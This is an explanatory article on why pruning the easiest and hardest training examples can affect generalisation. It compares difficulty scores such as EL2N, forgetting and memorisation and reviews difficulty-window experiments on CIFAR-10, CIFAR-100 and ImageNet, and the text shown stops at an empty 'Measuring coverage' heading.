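# Why dropping the easiest and hardest training examples can improve generalisation

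## What makes a training example easy or hard?

Data pruning means deleting chosen examples from a machine-learning model's training set, before or during training, and training on the rest. Its main purpose is to reduce the compute that training needs. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), a paper on merging models, summarises in passing a puzzling result from pruning experiments. Removing a large fraction of the easy examples can have little effect on a model, and removing a small fraction of the hardest ones can improve its results on new data. Any explanation depends on what "easy" and "hard" mean, and researchers measure them in several ways that do not always agree.

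Most of these experiments use neural networks that sort pictures into classes. Such a network has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Each training example is a picture with a label such as "cat" or "truck". A training algorithm feeds the pictures through the network in batches, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of the mismatch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run often takes 200 epochs. Researchers then try the network on a test set, which comes from the same source but was not used in training. Generalisation is performance on such new examples, measured by error or loss. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

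Overfitting is fitting details of the training set that do not recur in new data. Neural networks have ample capacity to do this. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, and the same networks with the same settings still fitted the training set perfectly. They got about 90% of test pictures wrong, the same as guessing among ten classes. Yet networks trained on the true labels also reach very low training error and do well on the test set, a puzzle that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes up. So to explain why deleting a few odd pictures helps, one has to show that fitting them worsens predictions on other pictures, not just that the network memorised them.

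### The pruning experiment

The usual procedure, described by Freese and Theunissen (2026) in *Data Pruning*, is to rank the training examples by a score, delete some of them according to the ranking, then retrain the model on the rest and test it. For instance, in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) averaged each picture's score over ten training runs, deleted the lowest-scoring pictures, and trained four new networks from fresh random weights on the rest. Starting from fresh weights matters because the scoring networks had already trained on the deleted pictures. Repeating the procedure while keeping many different amounts of data gives a curve of test accuracy against the fraction of the training set kept.

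A graph of pruning results should include two baselines, a model trained on a random subset of the same size and a model trained on all the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full set gives 95% accuracy and a random half gives 92%. If a pruned half gives 94%, it beats the random baseline, so the score used for pruning helps identify which examples to keep. If it gives 95%, it also matches the full set, so the deleted half was unnecessary, at least while the other half stayed. If it gives 95.5%, it beats the full set, which can't be explained by the deleted examples being merely unnecessary. Either some of them were doing harm, or something else about the training changed along with the data.

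Comparisons between a subset and the full dataset often change more than the amount of data. To make the comparison fair, Paul and colleagues used 78,000 weight updates whatever the size of the subset. At 128 pictures per update, that is about 200 epochs on 50,000 pictures and 400 on 25,000, so a network with half the data saw each picture twice as often. Using the same number of epochs for both, or tuning the settings separately for each size, would be just as defensible and could give a different result. Researchers who report that a subset matches the full set therefore need to state how they made the comparison fair.

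Random selection is also a strong baseline. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, a survey of methods for choosing subsets, that random selection needs no extra computation and already captures much of the variety in a large, repetitive dataset. Freese and Theunissen could delete roughly 40% of their CIFAR-10 training images using either of two well-known scores with a negligible drop in accuracy. A random subset of the same size was only about two points less accurate, so the result is mostly due to the repetitiveness of CIFAR-10 rather than the scores.

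### Four difficulty scores

A difficulty score is a number that ranks examples from easiest to hardest for a given kind of model. The simplest is the margin. A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, define the margin as

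margin = (logit of the labelled class) − (largest logit among the other classes)

An example with a large positive margin lies far on the correct side of the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. A margin near zero means the example is close to the boundary, and a negative margin means the network's answer is wrong. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) uses the equivalent for a perceptron, a one-layer linear classifier. With weights J, input x and a label y of +1 or −1, the margin is y(J · x). Computing a network's margins takes only one briefly trained network and one pass over the data.

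EL2N, short for "error L2 norm", comes from Paul and colleagues. Let p be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and let y be a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. Then

EL2N = average over training runs of ‖p − y‖

where the bars stand for the length of the vector: square each entry, add them up, take the square root. The measurement happens early, typically after 10 or 20 epochs. Paul and colleagues derived the score as a cheap stand-in for the size of an example's gradient, its pull on the weights. Ten networks at 20 epochs each make 200 epochs, the price of one complete run. One network would be cheaper still, but subsets that Paul and colleagues chose with a single network's scores trained clearly worse models than subsets chosen with the ten-run average.

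Toneva and colleagues proposed the forgetting score, which uses the whole course of training:

forgetting score = number of times the network gets the example right at one check and wrong at the next

The count of how often a network forgets an example is updated only when that example comes up in a batch, so it is a lower bound and takes almost no extra computation during training. An example that the network never gets right receives an infinite score. In CIFAR-10, 15,628 training pictures (31.3%) were learnt and then never forgotten in any of five runs. These all score zero, so the score can't rank the easiest examples, and the order in which they are dropped is random.

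The memorisation score asks for a different experiment. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it for example i as

memorisation = P(correct on i, after training with i) − P(correct on i, after training without i)

A score near 0 means the network can learn the answer from the rest of the training set, while a score near 1 means it gets the example right only because that example was in the set. Computing the scores directly requires retraining the network many times without each example, which Feldman and Zhang estimated would take millions of runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Each picture was left out of the training data for about 1,200 networks, which the researchers could compare with the networks that had trained on it. This takes far less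 computation than the direct method, but still thousands of times as much as a forgetting score.

### One number, several causes

Take a network that separates cats from dogs, and three pictures that carry the label "cat". With two classes, the two entries of the error vector have the same size, so EL2N works out as √2 × (1 − the probability of "cat"). For a single network:

| Probability of "cat" | Error vector | EL2N | Margin |
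|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | (−0.99, 0.99) | 1.40 | −4.6 |

The third picture's EL2N score of 1.40 is close to the maximum of √2, about 1.41. The picture may show a dog mislabelled as a cat, or a real cat that is hairless and photographed from above, the only one of its kind in the set. Deleting the dog would remove a misleading example, but deleting the hairless cat would remove the only correct example of such an animal. Nobody can tell from the score which case it is, because it would be 1.40 in both.

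Real data contain the same mixture. The CIFAR-10 pictures with the lowest EL2N are plain, typical views of their class. Those with the highest are blurry, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds, and Paul and colleagues also report label errors among them. Memorisation scores mix these cases too. Feldman and Zhang describe pictures with scores near 1 as atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

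Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, planted eight varieties of hard example in datasets and measured how well 13 scoring methods found them, over more than 14,000 set-ups. They distinguish wrong labels from outliers, which come from outside the data's own distribution (a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits), and from atypical examples, which are rare but valid. The methods detected random label errors far more easily than atypical examples, and none of them can identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains. This matters because outliers are candidates for removal, while a shortage of atypical examples may be a reason to collect more. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, explain that wrongly labelled examples are confused with difficult, correctly labelled ones because both tend to have high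 loss and low confidence, and the network learns both late. A filter built on any of these signs therefore discards the two together, though some measures separate them better than others.

### Hard for which model, and when?

How difficult an example is depends on the rest of the training set. Suppose a training set contains ten nearly identical photographs of a white aeroplane against a blue sky. Each has a memorisation score near zero, because a network can learn the same thing from the other nine. Deleting nine of them may well raise the last one's score sharply, although the image itself is unchanged. Pruning by a fixed ranking ignores this. When Freese and Theunissen kept only a tiny share of the data, networks trained on the highest-scoring examples did worse than those trained on a random subset, and worse even than those trained on the lowest-scoring examples.

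An example's difficulty score also depends on when it is computed. Toneva and colleagues found that the forgetting ranking on CIFAR-10 settles after about 75 of 200 epochs and is already a usable approximation after 25. Before training starts, there seems to be little to measure. Paul and colleagues at first reported that a gradient-based score computed on untrained networks could pick good subsets of the training data, but a software bug had produced this result, and they withdrew it in a corrected version of the paper.

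Even with the data and the timing fixed, the difficulty ranking varies by chance from run to run. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained one type of network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared rankings that each averaged five runs. The median example moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000, depending on the score. Hard examples generally varied more than easy ones, which makes it difficult to identify exactly the hardest few hundred. Changing the type of network shifts the scores further. For most scores, the values for eight well-chosen images were enough to tell which of two architectures had produced them.

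Paul and colleagues, however, pruned data for one architecture using EL2N scores from another and lost no accuracy. Both findings can be true, because pruning only requires that an example fall on the right side of a cut, and swapping one borderline example for another of similar difficulty probably changes little. Some support for this comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its attempts at problems and difficulty is usually measured by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In one test in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a better way of measuring pass rates cut disagreement with a much more thorough reference measurement from 6.7% to 4.9%, but final accuracy changed by less than 0.8 points.

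How closely the scores agree depends on which ones are compared. Among scores that come from tracking a network during training, Kwok and colleagues found that a single shared component accounts for about 85% of the variation, so margin, EL2N and forgetting largely measure the same thing. Memorisation seems to be an exception. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between it and EL2N on 1,015 CIFAR-100 images, but that test may understate the link. Feldman and Zhang had identified 1,015 pairs of CIFAR-100 training and test images in which the training image strongly influences the test image, considering only training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25. If the 1,015 images came from that selection, the comparison left out the easy ones, where agreement is most likely.

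### The rival explanations

Five accounts bear on why the best subset might leave out both ends of such a ranking, and more than one may be right. The redundancy account is that easy examples mostly repeat what others in the set teach, so removing them changes little. The coverage account is that the kept examples need to be close to the cases met at test time, so any subset taken from only one end of the ranking is likely to do badly. The label-error account is that the hardest examples include wrong labels, and a network that overfits to them repeats the mistakes on new inputs. The fourth account favours keeping some hard examples, because they are the only representatives of a kind of input that will turn up again. Finally, part of the gain may come from extra training passes, because a network trained for the same number of steps on fewer examples sees each of them more often.

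## Which part of the difficulty range trains the best model?

The direct test is to rank a training set by difficulty, train a network on a block of neighbouring ranks, called a difficulty window, and repeat with the window moved along the ranking. The window stays the same size, so differences in test accuracy come from the difficulty of the examples, apart from chance. When experimenters deliberately add wrong labels, the best window moves towards easier examples. The experiments below use the datasets' published labels.

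Paul and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image network. They scored every picture by EL2N after 10 epochs and kept a window of 40% of the set, or 20,000 pictures. As they moved the window from easy pictures to harder ones, accuracy rose, then fell once the window included the very hardest. The best window left out the 500 or so highest-scoring pictures, 1% of the training set, and about 29,500 that were easier than the ones it kept. When they kept 50% instead, accuracy no longer fell at the hard end, and moving to harder pictures brought smaller and smaller gains.

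### The best window gets harder as it grows

Choi, Ki and Chung (2024) repeated the experiment over many window sizes in *BWS*, named after Best Window Selection, their method for finding a good window with little computation. They ranked CIFAR-10 by forgetting score, averaged over five runs, then moved the start of the window in steps of 5 percentage points and trained a ResNet18 on each window. In the table, rank 0% is the hardest picture and rank 100% the easiest. The last four columns give test accuracy in per cent.

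| Share kept | Ranks in best window | Best window | Hardest examples | Easiest examples | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50–60% | 82.67 | 56.34 | 71.09 | 78.43 |
| 20% | 25–45% | 89.06 | 79.08 | 80.42 | 86.87 |
| 30% | 15–45% | 91.80 | 89.45 | 84.47 | 89.91 |
| 40% | 5–45% | 93.59 | 93.08 | 86.96 | 91.66 |
| 50% | 0–50% | 94.54 | 94.54 | – | 92.83 |
| 75% | 0–75% | 95.23 | 95.23 | – | 94.40 |
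| 90% | 0–90% | 95.37 | 95.37 | – | 95.08 |

The best window beats the random baseline at every size, by 4.2 points when 10% of the pictures are kept, 1.7 points at 50% and 0.3 points at 90%. Its position depends heavily on its size. With 5,000 pictures, the best window lies just on the easy side of the middle. With 20,000 it almost reaches the hard end, and from 25,000 upwards it starts with the hardest picture, so it drops only easy ones. As the share kept grows from 20% to 40%, the easy edge of the best window stays at the 45% rank, so the window gains only harder pictures.

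Including the hardest pictures lowers accuracy by 26 points when 10% of the data is kept, but by only half a point when 40% is kept. The half-point difference is uncertain because Choi and colleagues separately trained networks on the top 40% by forgetting score and got 93.41%, against 93.08% in the table, although the two subsets should be nearly identical. They also picked each best window by its test accuracy, which favours lucky runs. Their steps of 5% of the data, or 2,500 pictures, are too coarse to detect an effect that involves only 500 pictures, like the one Paul and colleagues found.

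### Other datasets and other networks

Choi and colleagues did the same with a 50-layer network, ResNet50, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The rank at which the best window starts moves towards the hard end on all three datasets, but at different rates:

| Share kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
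| 20% | 25% | 55% | 15% |
| 30% | 15% | 40% | 5% |
| 40% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 75% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On CIFAR-100, the best 10% window is the 80–90% band, which is almost the easiest part of the data. Choi and colleagues' explanation is that the network first needs typical examples because a tenth of CIFAR-100 has only 50 images per class, compared with 500 for CIFAR-10. This doesn't account for the ImageNet result, where a tenth of the data has about 130 images per class, yet the best window is harder than on CIFAR-10.

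These positions are approximate. On CIFAR-100 with 30% of the examples kept, every window starting between the 20% and 45% ranks reached 65.3% to 67.5% accuracy, and the best window's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across runs. On ImageNet with 10% kept, windows starting anywhere from the 0% to the 70% rank reached 45.5% to 49.2%, compared with 45.9% for random selection.

ImageNet's hardest tenth looks harmless only when the forgetting score defines "hardest". Choi and colleagues got 45.84% accuracy from the hardest tenth by forgetting score, but 20.42% when they ranked by EL2N. Part of the reason may be how the forgetting score treats pictures the network never gets right, which have a very high EL2N. Choi and colleagues define the score as a plain count of forgetting events. A network can't forget what it never learnt, so these pictures score zero and rank among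 the easiest.

The best part of the range also depends on the network. Choi and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using ResNet18's difficulty ranking. When they kept 50% of the images, the hardest half gave 83.45% accuracy, less than a random half (84.55%) or the best window (85.09%). For ResNet18, the hardest half was the best window. Unlike the small network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet did better with the hardest images than with random ones. Fine-tuned on only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, it reached 98.05%, about the same as the best window (98.06%) and better than a random 10% (97.42%). A ResNet18 trained from random weights on nearly the same images reached 56%.

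### What goes wrong with the hardest fifth

To find out why the hardest examples make a poor training set, Choi and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five equal parts by forgetting score, trained a ResNet18 on each, and tested every network on all five. Networks trained on harder parts generally did better everywhere, including on easier pictures they had never seen. For example, the network trained on the second-hardest fifth also classified the easier 60% of the set well. The exception was the network trained on the hardest fifth, whose accuracy dropped sharply on all four easier parts.

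They then looked at the features, the list of numbers that a network computes for a picture just before its final layer. In a good classifier, pictures of one class have similar features and different classes lie far apart. The researchers measured this on the test pictures with

scatter = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where Σ_W describes how much features vary within a class, Σ_B describes how far apart the class averages are, † marks a pseudo-inverse and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A low value means tight, well-separated classes. Since the five parts are also 20% windows, the sliding-window experiment supplies their test accuracies:

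| Trained on ranks | Test accuracy | Scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% (hardest) | 79.08% | 9.33 |
| 20–40% | 88.33% | 1.68 |
| 40–60% | 88.06% | 1.99 |
| 60–80% | 85.37% | 2.60 |
| 80–100% (easiest) | 80.42% | 3.35 |
| All the data | 95.40% | 1.04 |

Training on the hardest fifth of the examples gives about the same poor accuracy as training on the easiest fifth. The scatter is far worse with the hardest fifth, so the network seems not to have learnt what an ordinary member of each class looks like.

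The coverage account predicts this, because a set of odd views contains few of the plain pictures that make up most of the test set. Wrong labels concentrated at the hard end could also cause it, and the five-way split can't distinguish the two explanations. The vision transformer result favours coverage, because that network had already learnt general visual features from another dataset and the hardest tenth did it no harm, even though any wrong labels in that tenth remained.

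### Is an unbroken block the right shape?

A window keeps every example between two difficulty ranks and none outside them, which is a crude way to choose a subset. Choi and colleagues tried two looser methods on CIFAR-10. One used a pair of half-width windows placed anywhere in the difficulty range, and the other sampled randomly from a window twice as wide as needed.

| Share kept | One window | Two half-width windows | Draw from a double-width window |
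|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.67 | 83.04 | 82.37 |
| 20% | 89.06 | 89.16 | 89.01 |
| 30% | 91.80 | 92.02 | 91.72 |
| 40% | 93.59 | 93.67 | 92.62 |

The two bands in the best pairs were close together in difficulty. At 40% kept, for example, the best pair combined the 5–25% and 30–50% bands. Mixing very easy and very hard pictures was not the best choice at any size. The pairs' small advantage over single windows is probably luck, because at 10% kept there are 190 possible pairs but only 19 single windows, and the best result tends to look better when there are more tries.

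Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distill on a Diet*, reached a different conclusion. They studied knowledge distillation, in which a network called the student learns from the predictions of an already trained teacher as well as from the labels. They gave each picture a normalised rank s, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest, and drew pictures with probability proportional to

s^(α−1) × (1−s)^(β−1)

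Setting α = β = 1 gives random selection, and setting both above 1 gives a smooth hump. For instance, α = 3 and β = 5 put the peak a third of the way from the hard end but still select a few pictures from elsewhere. The algorithm adjusts α and β by training a low-compute stand-in for the student, a single linear layer on the teacher's features, and measuring its validation loss.

At every subset size, the learned curve beat windows that Wu and colleagues cut from the same ranking using the method from *BWS*. On CIFAR-10, the curve scored 91.30% and the window 86.50% with 20% of the data kept, and 95.38% and 94.82% with 50% kept. At 10% kept, replacing some of the window's pictures with random ones from outside it also raised accuracy. But some of the gap may come from badly placed windows, because doubling the data from 10% to 20% raised the window's accuracy only from 86.20% to 86.50%, a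 suspiciously small gain.

Without a teacher, the smooth curve and Choi and colleagues' windows beat random selection on CIFAR-10 by similar margins. With 10% of the data kept, the margin is 5.3 points for the curve and 4.2 for the windows. With 50% kept, it is 1.4 for the curve and 1.7 for the windows. The two teams used different training recipes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the gain comes from choosing most of the subset from the right difficulty range, and that the exact shape of the distribution matters less.

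### Taking the middle directly

If the best subset leaves out both the easiest and hardest examples, one could simply keep the middle instead of searching for that subset, as *Moderate Coreset* (2023) proposes. The paper argues that the best range of scores changes with the situation, but that examples near the median score represent the whole set reasonably well in every situation. The method measures how far each example's features lie from the centre of its class and keeps the examples closest to the median distance.

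In Choi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, this method did worse than random selection at every subset size from 10% of the data upwards. At 40%, for instance, it scored 90.63% and random selection scored 91.66%. The central window in their own sliding-window tests, which covered the 30% to 70% ranks at that size, also did worse than random selection, scoring 91.11%. The central window tied with random selection at 30% and beat it at 10% and 20%, so the middle is a good choice only when the subset is small.

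A different score removes both ends more selectively. *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) scores each picture by the standard deviation of the network's probability for the correct label over ten consecutive epochs, averaged over the whole run. This probability stays near 1 for a picture that the network learns at once and near 0 for one that it never learns, so both get low scores. If the probability alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.21. Keeping the pictures with the highest scores therefore drops many of the easiest and many of the hardest with a single cut.

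He and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a more modern image network. When they kept 50% of the examples, random selection beat every method except *Moderate Coreset* and their own, which did best. *Moderate Coreset* did better here than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the data and network were different.

### Finding the window without training on every one

Training a network on every candidate window would cost more than pruning saves. Choi and colleagues replace those runs with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and has an exact solution. The procedure is:

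1. Train a network for 20 epochs on a random subset the same size as the window, and use it to turn every training picture into a list of features (512 numbers for ResNet18, plus a constant).
2. For each candidate window and each class, set the target y to 1 for pictures of that class and 0 for the rest, and solve w = (λI + XXᵀ)⁻¹Xy. Here X holds the features of the window's pictures, I is the identity matrix, and λ = 1 is the penalty.
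3. Use the resulting linear classifier on the full training set, giving each picture the class with the highest output, and keep the window whose classifier gets the most pictures right.

Each solution needs one small matrix inversion. Once the scores and features are ready, trying all the windows for CIFAR-10 takes less than 11 seconds. The method never uses the test set, so its results also show how much choosing windows by test accuracy had inflated the results of the best ones. When keeping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, it chose windows starting at 55%, 30%, 15% and 5%, compared with the true best starts of 50%, 25%, 15% and 5%, and lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy. It was less reliable on ImageNet, where at 10% kept it chose a start of 70% instead of 40%. Accuracy fell from 49.21% to 46.64%, losing most of the advantage over random selection.

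Choosing a window whose average gradient points in the same direction as that of the full dataset worked worse. With 10% of CIFAR-10 kept, this rule chose the 20–30% band, which gave 74.77% accuracy, less than a random subset.

In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) avoid searching for the best window. They train once on the full dataset with the same compute budget as the final run, and keep the images whose EL2N is still fluctuating near the end, reasoning that these are the ones a network can learn within that budget. With ResNet18 on ImageNet, this reached 12.57% accuracy at 10 images per class, against 10.53% for the best window. At 100 per class, the two were about equal (47.40% and 47.76%).

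### How much depends on the labels

Dey and colleagues also trained on the same subsets with different kinds of label. Besides ordinary labels they used soft labels, for which a teacher trained on all of ImageNet supplies a probability for every class. In the weaker version each picture has one fixed soft label. In the stronger one, the teacher labels every altered copy of the picture that the student sees. At 100 pictures per class, about 8% of ImageNet, accuracy was:

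| Labels | Best window | Hardest by EL2N | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.18% | 12.75% | 40.89% |
| One soft label per picture | 56.05% | 52.36% | 55.65% |
| Soft label for every altered copy | 63.32% | 62.05% | 62.87% |

With ordinary labels, the best difficulty window beats a random subset by more than 6 points, and the hardest pictures are nearly useless. Soft labels almost erase both differences. A single class name for a strange picture gives the model little information and may mislead it, whereas a soft label is a list of probabilities that includes information about other classes, which the teacher learned from the full dataset. Dey and colleagues add that difficulty scores are closer together under soft labels, so pictures contribute more equally.

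Wu and colleagues found that the choice of training examples still mattered when the student model also learned from a teacher. With 70% of ImageNet kept and half their usual number of updates, their subset gave 61.35% accuracy and a random subset gave 57.48%. The choice may still have mattered because their students learn partly from the ordinary labels.

### Against the full dataset

On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, no window beat the full set. The best window that kept 90% of the data reached 95.37% accuracy, against 95.40% for the full set, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.08 points. That window dropped only easy pictures. The largest one that also dropped hard pictures kept 40% of the data and reached 93.59%, 1.8 points below the full set. So on this dataset, dropping the hardest examples makes a small subset better than other small subsets, but not better than the full set.

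On CIFAR-100, the 75% window that skips the hardest 5% scored 78.42%, close to the full set's 78.81%. The 90% window, which drops only easy pictures, scored 79.00%. In another of Choi and colleagues' comparisons, keeping the top 90% by forgetting score, which should give almost the same subset, scored 79.69%. Because those two results differ by 0.69 points, gains of 0.2 or even 0.9 points over the full set are weak evidence that dropping examples helps. On ImageNet no window matched the full set, and the closest scored 75.28% against 75.85%.

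He and colleagues nearly matched the full set's accuracy after dropping both the easiest and hardest examples. Training on 75% of ImageNet gave 79.54%, against 79.58% for all of it, and a second network, ConvNeXt, reached 78.77% against 78.79%. The only clear improvements over the full set come from distillation. Wu and colleagues' students reached 74.02% on half of ImageNet, against 73.54% on all of it. Part of that gain may come from seeing each image more often, since both groups of students got the same number of updates.

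## Why can easy examples be dropped, and when does that stop working?

On CIFAR-10, the best window dropped only easy pictures whenever at least half of the training set was kept. According to the redundancy account, such cuts do little harm because easy examples mostly repeat what others teach. This account has a simple mathematical basis, but it is limited because an example is redundant only while the examples it repeats are still in the set.

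### A small gradient means a small influence

An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. At each update, the training algorithm adds up the gradients of the examples in a batch and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Paul and colleagues worked out how much one example can affect what the network learns about another in a single update.

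Pick any example and call its gradient g\*. Call the gradients of the examples in the batch g₁ to gₙ, and the step size η. For a small step, the loss on the chosen example falls by about

fall in loss = η × (g\* · g₁ + g\* · g₂ + … + g\* · gₙ)

Deleting example j takes one term out of the sum. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, which gives the lemma:

change in the fall ≤ c × ‖gⱼ‖, where c = η × ‖g\*‖

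The constant c is the same for every example, so ranking examples by gradient length ranks them by the largest effect that deleting each one could have. Paul and colleagues call this length, averaged over training runs, the GraNd score. EL2N approximates it because the gradient is a sum of one vector per class, each multiplied by the network's error on that class. If those vectors are about equally long and roughly at right angles, the length of the sum is proportional to the length of the error vector.

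The lemma gives a reason to delete low-scoring examples but no reason to keep high-scoring ones, because a short gradient guarantees a small influence while a long gradient doesn't guarantee a large one. The exact change is η × ‖g\*‖ × ‖gⱼ‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, so at a right angle it is zero however long gⱼ is. Long gradients can also cancel each other, as Paul and colleagues point out. For example, a dog labelled "cat" and a similar dog with the right label pull the weights in nearly opposite directions.

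It also covers just one deletion and one step. When many examples are deleted at once, their bounds add up. In the earlier cat-and-dog table, the easy picture had an EL2N of 0.014 and the hard one 1.40, so by this measure deleting a hundred easy pictures could matter as much as deleting the hard one. A more serious problem, as with the ten aeroplane photographs, is that the last of a group of similar pictures will have a long gradient once the others have gone.

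The analysis is hard to extend to a whole training run because the vectors change as the weights do. Paul and colleagues analysed a simplified network with a single output and fixed vectors. In that network, the summed bound depends on the example's total error over training, so an example that the network learns quickly and keeps classifying correctly gets a low score. The error is at least a half each time the network gets an example wrong, so an example that it forgets many times must have a large total error, which links gradient length to the forgetting score.

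### Examples the network never forgets

Toneva and colleagues tested the redundancy idea by deleting the least-forgotten examples first. On CIFAR-10 they could delete 30% of the training pictures with no visible loss of accuracy, and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 points. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted pictures at random instead. The table also gives their results on two versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and their CIFAR-100 figures as reported in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019).

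| Dataset | Never forgotten | Removable without loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.62% | 8% |

How many examples are redundant depends on the dataset and the network. The shuffled version of MNIST rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way, which loses no information but destroys the local patterns, such as strokes, that the network used here relies on. The network then forgets more of the digits and needs more of them for training. On both versions of MNIST, the share of examples that can be removed is smaller than the share that is never forgotten, so some of the easy examples have to stay.

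Toneva and colleagues also tested whether hard examples can replace easy ones. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained a network on the two groups, switching every 20 epochs. Its accuracy on the hard group dropped sharply while it trained on the easy group, but its accuracy on the easy group fell very little while it trained on the hard one. This shows that hard pictures can maintain what a network already knows about easy ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could teach it that from scratch.

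Paul and colleagues found that how a network handles easy pictures is settled early in training. They copied a network partway through training, trained the two copies on differently ordered batches, and measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises along this line, the copies have reached different solutions. On the 1,000 pictures with the lowest EL2N, the loss did not rise even when the copies were made very early in training. On the 1,000 with the highest EL2N, it stopped rising only when the copies were made much later.

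Toneva and colleagues compare hard examples to the support vectors of a support vector machine. This classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from both classes, and the support vectors are the training points that fix the boundary's position. Suppose three cats lie on a line at −9, −6 and −1, and three dogs at 1, 2 and 3. The boundary is at 0, halfway between the nearest cat and the nearest dog. Deleting the other four animals leaves it there. Deleting the cat at −1 instead moves it to −2.5, so a new cat at −1 would be classified as a dog. Linear networks trained by gradient descent approach such a boundary when a line can separate the classes. For deep networks the comparison is only an analogy, partly because they also have to learn from the data where on the line each picture belongs.

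### No harm, but no gain

The best-known result of this kind is that half of CIFAR-10 can be dropped. Paul and colleagues trained on the half with the highest EL2N and got slightly higher accuracy than with the full set. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, 2022) got 95.29% from the most-forgotten half, against 95.23% from all the data and 93.40% from a random half. The result depends somewhat on the method, since Zheng, Liu and colleagues' top half by EL2N gave only 94.61%, and Choi and colleagues' most-forgotten half gave accuracy 0.9 points below the full set. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues could drop only a quarter of the images, losing at most about one point of accuracy.

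If the dropped examples are redundant, the pruned set should match the full set and beat a random subset, which still contains some redundant examples. But redundancy doesn't explain why a pruned set would beat the full one. A real gain would need another cause, such as extra training passes. Paul's and Zheng's teams both used a fixed number of weight updates, so training went through the smaller pruned sets more times.

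### Where keeping the hardest examples fails

Choi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 showed that deleting only easy examples stops working when few examples remain. Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the most-forgotten pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the accuracy from training on each subset minus the accuracy from training on a random subset of the same size, in percentage points.

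| Share kept | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.2 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| 50% | +0.6 | +1.9 | −2.5 |
| 30% | +1.4 | −0.4 | −27.2 |
| 20% | – | −25.2 | −33.1 |
| 10% | −23.0 | −45.0 | −28.8 |

When only 10% of CIFAR-10 was kept, training on the most-forgotten pictures gave 34.03% accuracy, compared with 79.04% for a random subset. As more examples are dropped, keeping the most-forgotten ones fails first on CIFAR-100, which these results suggest is the least redundant of the three datasets, and last on SVHN, which Zheng and colleagues describe as the simplest task.

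The size of the collapse varies between teams. *D2 Pruning* (Maharana, Yadav and Bansal, 2023) reports 46.3% accuracy for the most-forgotten 10% of CIFAR-10, while Choi and colleagues got 56.34%. Both are far below random selection. The same failure occurs with text. Maharana and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Of 2,000 reviews, the 10% with the highest EL2N gave 50.3% accuracy, no better than guessing, while a random 10% gave 81.3%. So pretraining doesn't always prevent this collapse when a model is trained on only hard examples, although it did for Choi and colleagues' vision transformer.

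On ImageNet, training on the most-forgotten 10% of pictures gave about the same accuracy as training on a random subset (52.28% against 52.34%). Zheng and colleagues attribute this to ties in the forgetting scores. They counted forgetting over only 90 epochs, so a picture could be forgotten at most 45 times, and over a million pictures shared those few scores. Choosing among tied pictures at random makes the subset more like a random one. With EL2N, which has no such ties, training on the hardest 10% gave 12.99% accuracy.

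### Measuring coverage

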